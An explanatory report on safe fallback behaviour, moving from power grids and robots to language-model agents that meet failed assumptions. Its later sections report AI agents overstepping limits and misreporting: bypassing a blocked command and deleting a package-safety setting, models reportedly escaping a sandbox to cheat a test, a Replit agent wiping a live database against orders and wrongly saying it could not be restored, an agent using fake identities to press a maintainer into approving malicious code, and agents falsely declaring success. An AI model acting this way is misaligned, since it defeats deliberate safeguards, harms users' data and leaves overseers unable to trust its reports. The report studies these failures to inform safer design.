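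Grids have a less drastic response to a shortage of supply. Each time the frequency falls below one of several limits, relays disconnect a few per cent of customers, until supply and demand match again. Like a trip, this depends on one physical quantity and requires no diagnosis, but it leaves most people with power. Operators choose beforehand which districts to disconnect and can keep hospitals connected. Disconnecting customers would be the wrong response to high voltage, though, because it usually raises the voltage further.

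### Robots that hold a load or work near people

Machinery manufacturers have mostly treated power-off as the safe state, although Pilz, a safety equipment maker, notes that a hard stop may create further hazards. The current standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), accordingly has separate clauses on stopping, holding a position, losing power and moving the robot without drive power. Rescuers may need to move an unpowered robot to free someone trapped under its arm.

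A gripper held closed by a spring stays closed when the power fails, which keeps an engine block from falling but also keeps a caught hand trapped. A gripper that needs air pressure to stay closed will release the hand if it loses pressure, but it will also drop the engine block. If the robot cannot identify what it is gripping, staying closed is probably the better default, because nobody can catch a falling engine block. This holds only if the grip is too weak to crush a hand and people can open it without power.

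The standard's 2025 edition is also more specific about individual safety functions. It largely drops the old requirement that they all meet the same reliability level, according to IBF Solutions, a consultancy. This edition became a harmonised standard under EU machinery law on 7 September 2026.

### Robots that nobody can fetch

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes underwater robots, among others, from its scope, so their designers have to look elsewhere for a definition of a safe state. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that inspect pier supports and return to the surface if a fault occurs or the battery runs low. Surfacing is an unusually good fallback because a robot slightly lighter than water would rise without power, but it fails if ice or a tunnel roof blocks the way up.

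*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that patrols a nuclear store. Its safety controller compares each radiation reading with two limits. If the reading exceeds only the lower limit, the robot slows down and continues its patrol. If the reading exceeds both, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. The scenario is illustrative, and the researchers checked mathematical models of it but did not test it in a real store.

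The design slows the robot partly to limit its exposure, but a slower robot spends longer in the radiation and absorbs more. Suppose the robot is 10 metres into a 30-metre stretch where the dose rate is 2 grays an hour. Its normal speed is half a metre per second, and its electronics fail after 100 grays.

| Response | Time left in the stretch | Further dose to the robot (grays) |
|---|---|---|
| Halt and wait for a day | 24 hours | 48 |
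| Continue at half speed | 80 seconds | 0.044 |
| Continue at full speed | 40 seconds | 0.022 |
| Turn back at full speed | 20 seconds | 0.011 |

Halting, the equivalent of a trip, is by far the worst option for the robot here because its electronics would fail after about two days. Anyone who went to fetch it would reach the UK's annual limit for radiation workers, 20 millisieverts, in about 36 seconds. Continuing at either speed adds very little dose if the radiation gets no stronger ahead, but the robot cannot determine that in advance. Turning back means abandoning the inspection, but the robot would follow a route it has just measured.

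Halting makes more sense if the radiation may already have damaged the robot's navigation, since a moving robot could then hit the stored material. A better rule might be to turn back while the navigation passes its checks and halt only when it fails them. The controller in the paper also ignores operator commands once the robot has slowed or halted. This prevents unsafe overrides, but it also prevents an operator who knows a safe way back from guiding the robot along it.

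### What the standards allow a learned component to do

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three ways to combine AI with safety functions. The AI can be part of the function, a conventional function can guard equipment that the AI controls (an independent trip), or engineers can use AI to design the function.

The rules for using AI in safety functions are still incomplete. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the third edition of IEC 61508's general requirements as still in development, although voting closed on 13 November 2026. The draft divides AI software into three classes. Class I is broadly AI that existing safety methods can handle, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate methods yet. According to the draft scope published in BSI's *Functional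 safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only when combined with extra requirements in a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. The part of TS 22440 that contains examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. ISO's robot standard does not list AI among its main changes.

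A company that wants a neural network to decide when to trip a reactor therefore has little to build on, and a conventional trip is the safer choice anyway. British regulators seem to agree. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues report on a 2024 workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, where participants wanted tests to show that the AI and the safety system are independent. Participants also expected evidence on fallback modes and recovery from malfunctions.

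Google's data centres have used a guarded controller to manage cooling. As Google and DeepMind described it in 2018, neural networks predicted every five minutes how different cooling settings would affect energy use. The system discarded settings in which it had low confidence and chose the best of the rest within limits set by the operators. A local control system then checked that choice against its own limits, and operators could return the plant to its ordinary rules at any time. The controller cut cooling energy use by about 30% on average, even though the operators had confined it to a narrower range than the plant could handle.

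This fallback was easy to provide, because the ordinary rules already worked and an inefficient setting mostly wastes electricity. A wrong action would have passed both checks if the system rated it with high confidence and it stayed within the limits. Such a mistake could have worse consequences in a reactor. In 2022, a learned controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. That case is closer to the reactor example, but 35 days is too short to include many rare events.

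### Keeping unforeseen inputs out

A company can also put a system where fewer unforeseen inputs occur. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, judge that most deployed autonomous systems operate under significant restrictions on their surroundings, the people they deal with, or both. One example is a maintenance robot on a fenced solar farm. The judgement comes from a workshop discussion of 11 case studies rather than a count of deployments, and some of the cases, such as a competition in a simulated warehouse, were not deployments. Still, the judgement is consistent with the robot standard, which covers only workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults.

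Farrell and colleagues consider many of these restrictions deliberate and appropriate because they make a system feasible to deploy and certify. A fence has the same advantage as a trip, since it keeps out children, dogs and stray footballs without having to classify them.

The most obvious drawback of a fence is that some useful work cannot be done behind one. The workshop's fire-fighting drone, for example, has to fly up to burning buildings, and nobody can choose the site or clear the street beforehand.

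Restrictions can also become assumptions that nobody checks. In the nuclear inspection case at the 2024 workshop, the mission assumes that radiation levels stay stable once the robot is in the room, so the robot needs no radiation limits. Yet the controller with two limits is there to handle changes in radiation. Conditions also change inside fenced-off sites. Farrell and colleagues rated every case study they scored as facing a moderate amount of change in its surroundings, requirements or software.

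Alarms are harder to take seriously at a site where unforeseen inputs are rare. The monitor in the earlier example raised 526 false alarms for each real one. If a fence cuts unforeseen inputs from 100 in a million to one in a million, the same monitor raises more than 52,000 false alarms for each real one. Ordinary inputs will probably vary less behind the fence, which should reduce false alarms, but they would have to fall a hundredfold to restore the old ratio.

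The restriction also may not last. Participants in the 2024 workshop warned about companies reusing robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits. For example, a company might move a solar-farm robot to a public park because it had operated safely for ten years, even though it had encountered almost no members of the public in that time.

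## Language-model agents: adapting, asking or stopping when assumptions fail

Developers can also confine a software agent by running it in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment where its mistakes do little damage. But an agent that does real work needs access to real files, accounts and databases, which other people keep changing. A program may have gained new options since the language model's training ended. A folder may have become read-only, or the agent's account may have lost a permission. An instruction may be ambiguous, and two spreadsheets may show different totals for the same month.

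Such inputs would rarely trigger an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. A language model's training data includes many discussions of read-only folders, so the words "permission denied" are familiar even when the model's assumption about a particular machine is wrong. Comparing inputs with the training data is often impossible anyway because companies do not disclose that data, as Wang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026).

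Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent work out why an input is difficult and respond accordingly. It might look up an event that happened after its training, use a calculator for a twenty-digit multiplication, or pass the case to a person. It should then check the result and try something else if the check fails. They admit that their main formal result, that outside resources let a system handle more inputs than the model alone, is true by definition. The advice to check results is more useful, because language models often give a fluent wrong answer with no error message. An agent usually has time for this check, because an obstacle such as a read-only folder will still be there in an hour.

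### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how well agents cope when an assumption fails. Their method, AGNI, starts from tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as counting the errors in log files or starting a server:

1. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, attempts a task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
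2. The model lists what the attempts relied on that the instructions never mentioned, for example that the agent can write to a certain folder.
3. AGNI changes the computer so that one of these assumptions is false. The instructions and the criteria for success stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change.
4. AGNI keeps the new version only if the original solution now fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight fresh attempts. It discards the version if any attempt tried to cheat.

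One task was changed so that its log files used a different text encoding, which put invisible bytes between the letters, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious but repeated the search and reported that there were no errors. In another run, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted the errors correctly.

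Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of tasks, with five attempts at each version of each task. The table gives the average success rates.

| Test set | Pairs of tasks | Original version (%) | Changed version (%) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1 | 53.4 | 37% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6 | 37.6 | 41% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2 | 39.8 | 29% |

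AGNI selects changes that defeat the original solution, so these figures do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The comparison also favours GPT-5.5, because the tasks include only ones it had solved at least once. Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the absolute rates are probably out of date. The differences between models are more informative, because models that did well on the original tasks did not always do well on the changed ones. The next table covers the Endless Terminals tasks, and its last two columns describe attempts at the changed versions.

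| Model | Original (%) | Changed (%) | Repeated a failed approach (%) | Finished right after a failed or partial step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 9.8 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.1 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 17.4 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 21 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 16 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 31 |

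More reasoning helped some models but not all. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort, while Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

### Why seeing the evidence is not enough

When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, without advice on how to deal with it, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the success they had lost. Most agents did notice the change, but some then failed to identify the cause or find a way past it. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6% of its attempts, identified the cause in 78.5% and found a way past it in 77.5%. Grok-4.20 recognised a problem almost as often, in 80.0% of attempts, but identified the cause in only 55.3% and found a way past it in 47.1%.

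An agent that identified the cause before changing its approach was also more likely to complete the task. GPT-5.5 succeeded 96% of the time when it diagnosed the problem first and 68% when it did not. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. Some of this difference may arise because easier problems are easier both to diagnose and to fix. GPT-5.5 also did the labelling, which could have biased the results. Still, the individual runs fit the pattern. In one task, a list of three software releases contained a second copy of its header line, so the agent's script produced four files instead of three. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B opened the list, found the extra header and fixed the script. In another, it assumed a blank line was the cause without checking, tried to delete a file that did not exist, and declared the task complete with four files still there.

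Ordinary training improves this ability only slightly. Singh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning on 8,000 unmodified tasks. Its success rate on the original Endless Terminals test tasks rose from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on the changed versions it rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, success on the changed test tasks reached 29.5%, without lowering success on the originals. It rose to 37.9% when the model also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

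Rewarding the labels themselves added little. With one reward scheme, the model labeled a step as diagnosis or revision soon after a failure in 88.2% of attempts, up from 31.5%, but success on the changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The gains on TB-Lite were also small, with success on its changed tasks rising from 2.7% with ordinary training to 5.0% with the paired tasks.

### Accidents and prohibitions

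In every AGNI task, the agent is supposed to get past the obstacle. In one example from Singh and colleagues, a folder has become read-only, and the agent could adapt by restoring write access. In a real company, somebody may have locked that folder because auditors are examining it.

Some of AGNI's changes could only be accidents, such as a change to the encoding of log files that interferes with counting errors, but others look deliberate. In one task, AGNI intercepted `nohup`, a standard command for keeping a program running in the background, with a script that refused to start the server and reported "Operation not permitted". An administrator is unlikely to write such a script by mistake, yet the successful agent started the server without `nohup`. In another task, a setting in a system file stopped Python's package installer from searching for packages online, and the successful agent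 deleted the setting. The user's request for a working installer partly justifies this. But companies do block online packages on purpose, to keep out malicious code, and deleting the setting would remove that protection for everyone who uses the machine.

AGNI rejects attempts that break an explicit requirement of the task, but neither of these limits appeared in the instructions. Singh and colleagues recognise that completing a task can involve breaking operational constraints, and suggest future tests of whether agents respect access boundaries. Such tests also matter for training, because an agent trained on thousands of tasks in which it should overcome every obstacle might learn that obstacles are never intentional. The study did not measure whether this happened.

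A better test would pair two cases in which the agent finds a read-only folder. In one, the agent also finds a note saying that the folder is frozen until an audit ends, so it should stop. In the other, it can see from the change log that a faulty script altered the permissions an hour ago, and it has authority to repair them. An agent that always restores access, or always gives up, would pass only half of these tests.

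The permissions on the folder are identical in both versions, so the agent has to look elsewhere for the reason. It can read the full error message, check who made the change and when, and search the project's documents for a policy. A rule that names one particular action is more likely to be deliberate than a fault that breaks several unrelated things. Most obstacles on a programmer's own laptop are probably accidents, while many on a bank's payment server are deliberate.

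The agent should require stronger evidence to override a limit than to respect one, much as a self-driving car needs more certainty to obey someone waving it through a red light than someone holding up a hand. An attacker can easily write "this restriction is out of date" on a web page that the agent will read. A false note telling the agent to stop usually only wastes time.

An obstacle that arises automatically may still be a safeguard that an agent should respect. For example, Linux computers are often set to make a disk read-only when they detect errors on it, because further writing could destroy more data. An agent that forces the disk to accept writes again would defeat that protection.

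The decision resembles a diagnostic model's choice between answering and referring a case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overriding a deliberate lock does 500 units of harm and waiting for someone to answer a question costs 5. If p is the chance that the lock is deliberate, the agent should override it only if

500p < 5

which means p must be below 1%. An error message alone can rarely justify that much confidence. If nobody will answer until morning and the delay costs 50, the threshold rises to 10%. Now suppose the agent leaves the lock alone and saves its report in its own folder, which would do at most 10 units of harm if somebody objected. With an answer available at a cost of 5, it should do this without asking whenever p is below 50%.

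Taking another permitted route is usually better for an agent than removing an obstacle, but the other route can also defeat the obstacle's purpose. If a company has blocked a file because it contains malware, downloading a copy from another website is no better than lifting the block. The agent therefore has to consider what the obstacle would be meant to protect if someone had put it there deliberately.

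### What developers tell blocked agents to do

Singh did the AGNI work as an intern at Microsoft Research. In the same month, September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its own models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, for public consultation. The 37-page draft will guide the development of models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). THE Journal, a technology magazine, reported that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

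This rule would settle the case of an agent that knows the folder is frozen for an audit. *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) mentions an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, to cheat on a test. The rule applies there too, because a sandbox wall is certainly deliberate. But it does not help an agent decide whether an unexplained "permission denied" is deliberate. An agent that assumes every obstacle is deliberate will abandon many tasks over faults that its user would have wanted it to fix, while one that waits for proof will override some limits that nobody thought to document.

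In the constitution for its Claude models (January 2026), Anthropic lists a denied permission among the obstacles an agent may meet, and asks the model to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard does not apply. Anthropic considers it much better for the model to report that it cannot do the task as specified than to subvert the safeguard. This rightly makes the model presume that a safeguard applies, but it still relies on the model's judgement in the moment.

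OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists misunderstanding as one reason an assistant might pursue the wrong goal. In its example, a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes the files. OpenAI also wants agents to work within an agreed scope, which covers acceptable side effects and when to seek approval. In the desktop example, the agent could ask what the user meant, or move everything into a dated folder, which the user can undo in seconds. Moving the files makes progress whether the user wanted them tidied or deleted, and keeps both options open.

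### When agents ask and when they stop

AGNI's agents had nobody to ask, so the study can show only whether they stopped too soon. Depending on the model, between 11% and 31% of attempts did so, ending immediately after a failed or partial step. In one run of the package-installer task, GPT-OSS-120B failed to install a package, blamed the Python version without checking, and declared the repair complete. Stopping could have been reasonable if the agent had reported the failure. Claiming success is much worse, because the user then has no reason to look for the problem.

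Other studies have tested whether agents ask for help. In 2025, Eduardo Treviño and colleagues gave models requests with missing details or without a working tool for the job. Nearly all the models had difficulty recognising that something was missing; Claude was the exception. Letting a person supply the missing details helped when the request was incomplete, but did little when complex tools were broken. This is a reason for agents to work out which problem they face before asking, since a user may know what they want but not why a server is rejecting a password.

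Also in 2025, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from descriptions of software faults and asked agents to fix them. The models struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones, but did considerably better when they asked questions. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that on the most complex tasks its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This suggests that some deployed agents ask fairly readily, although the count doesn't measure whether the agent asked when it mattered.

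The delay a question causes depends on when the agent asks it. At the start of a task, the user is usually still at the keyboard and can resolve an ambiguous instruction in ten seconds. At two in the morning, the same question may go unanswered for seven hours. An agent can lose less time by checking the instructions for ambiguities before it begins, and by continuing with parts of the task that do not depend on the answer.

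### Separating proposals from decisions

An agent may also take a destructive step without asking. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it not to change anything without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

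The agent later wrote that it had panicked when it saw empty results from the database. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but if this one is right, the agent could have investigated the unexpected results at no risk. Empty results can mean that the data is gone or that the program has connected to the wrong database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. That is a better safeguard than a firmer instruction, since the agent had already ignored a clear one.

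*Never the Number* makes a more general proposal. A component that can fabricate, such as a language model, may influence which action the system proposes but never which action it executes. The paper develops the idea for systems that answer questions about company data, where the model helps the user to formulate a question but never produces the figure in the answer. Conventional software does the rest in three steps:

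1. It checks whether the request matches one of a fixed set of questions that people have written beforehand. If none matches, it refuses and suggests the nearest questions it can answer.
2. It restates the question in ordinary language, and the user confirms it.
3. It converts the confirmed question into a database query, always the same query for the same question.

The paper calls the refusal *structural abstention*, because the system has no way to express a request outside its list. This requires no estimate of whether to trust an answer. The diagnostic models that refer uncertain scans use *statistical abstention*, which means they produce an answer and then make such an estimate. Statistical abstention fails when the estimate is wrong, as it may well be for an unfamiliar input.

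For actions, the list would contain permitted effects instead of questions. If a user asked an agent to tidy a database, the agent might propose archiving old customers' records. The software would show the user "Move 1,240 customer records from the live database to the archive?" and, if the user agreed, do only that. Wiping the live database would not be on the list, so the agent could not do it, whatever it had concluded from the empty results.

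This approach limits the agent to actions that somebody has listed. Few lists would include the fixes that AGNI's successful agents found, such as cancelling an inherited setting that renamed files inside an archive. The paper recommends the approach only when requests are repetitive, errors do more harm than refusals, and users cannot check the work. A sensible compromise for a general agent would be to let it run reversible commands freely and apply the list to deletions, payments, messages and permission changes.

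Users might still confirm without reading, especially if they see dozens of requests a day, and whoever writes the link between a request and its effect could make a mistake that nobody notices. The paper's data system ran for about two years, but its author has not built a version for actions and offers it as a hypothesis.

An incident that Fortune (2026) reported in August gives some support for keeping the decision outside the model. An agent under test tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the safeguard worked because the agent could not approve the code itself. The account does not indicate that an unexpected input started this, but it shows that an agent may treat the person who approves its actions as an obstacle.

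### Tokens, money, time and retries

Providers charge for language models by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and users may limit the total cost, running time or number of attempts. Without such limits, an agent that misunderstands an obstacle can keep trying indefinitely. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026), a company paper that promotes its own remedy, cites a catalogue of 63 incidents that includes runaway loops and unlimited retries.

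The cost of a run grows faster than the number of turns, because the model normally rereads the whole transcript at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, an agent reads 272,000 tokens over 16 turns and 1,056,000 over 32, nearly four times as many. Providers often charge less for text the model has already read, which reduces the increase but does not eliminate it.

How often an agent should retry depends on the cause of the failure. If a server drops half of all requests at random, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time, but retrying won't help if the agent's account lacks permission. A developer can therefore allow several retries after a timeout but none after a refusal until the agent has changed something relevant. The developer should enforce these limits outside the model, because a model may keep repeating a failed approach. In AGNI's results, once GPT-5.4-mini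 had repeated a failed approach, its next step was another repetition half of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

Retrying can also do harm. If an agent sends a payment and the connection fails before the reply arrives, the payment may have gone through, and retrying could pay it twice. The agent should check the account before retrying. Better still, each payment can carry a unique number, so that the bank ignores a duplicate.

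Adapting takes extra steps, which a tight limit may not allow. In the AGNI study, the models that adapted best took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on the changed tasks than on the originals, while the weakest took less than one extra turn. A developer who bases the limit on ordinary runs may cut off an agent just as it identifies the problem.

An agent also needs to stop while it can still clean up, much as a drone has to keep enough charge to fly home. In the example above, the last three of the 32 turns use 186,000 tokens, so an agent that needs three turns to finish safely has to start closing down when it has used 870,000. An ordinary program should probably keep this count and signal the agent when to start, because it can count tokens exactly. BAGEN, a study Liu cites, found that leading models could not predict when their token budget would run out.

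When an agent closes down, it should leave the system in a state that other people can use. If it is halfway through moving records between two databases, it should finish or reverse the current batch, then release any locks. It should also restore any settings it changed temporarily. Database software can guarantee part of this by treating each batch as a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, even if the agent stops without warning.

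The agent should then write a note for whoever takes over, listing the original request, the changes it made and how to undo them, and what remains to be done. It should quote the error message exactly and keep it separate from its theory about the cause, which may be wrong. For the package installer, this note would have let a person find the problem in minutes: "pip is working again, but installing a package fails with 'No matching distribution found'; I have not checked the configuration."

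Some agents save such notes as lessons for later tasks, and may then apply them where they don't have permission. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, argue that a successful change is evidence that the change is useful, but does not give the agent permission to reuse it more widely. Suppose an agent, with its user's approval, deletes the setting that blocks online packages on a test machine, and saves the note "if packages will not install, delete this setting". Months later, it may follow that note on a server where the security team put the setting there on purpose. A safer note would record which machine the fix applied to, who approved it and, if known, why the setting was there.
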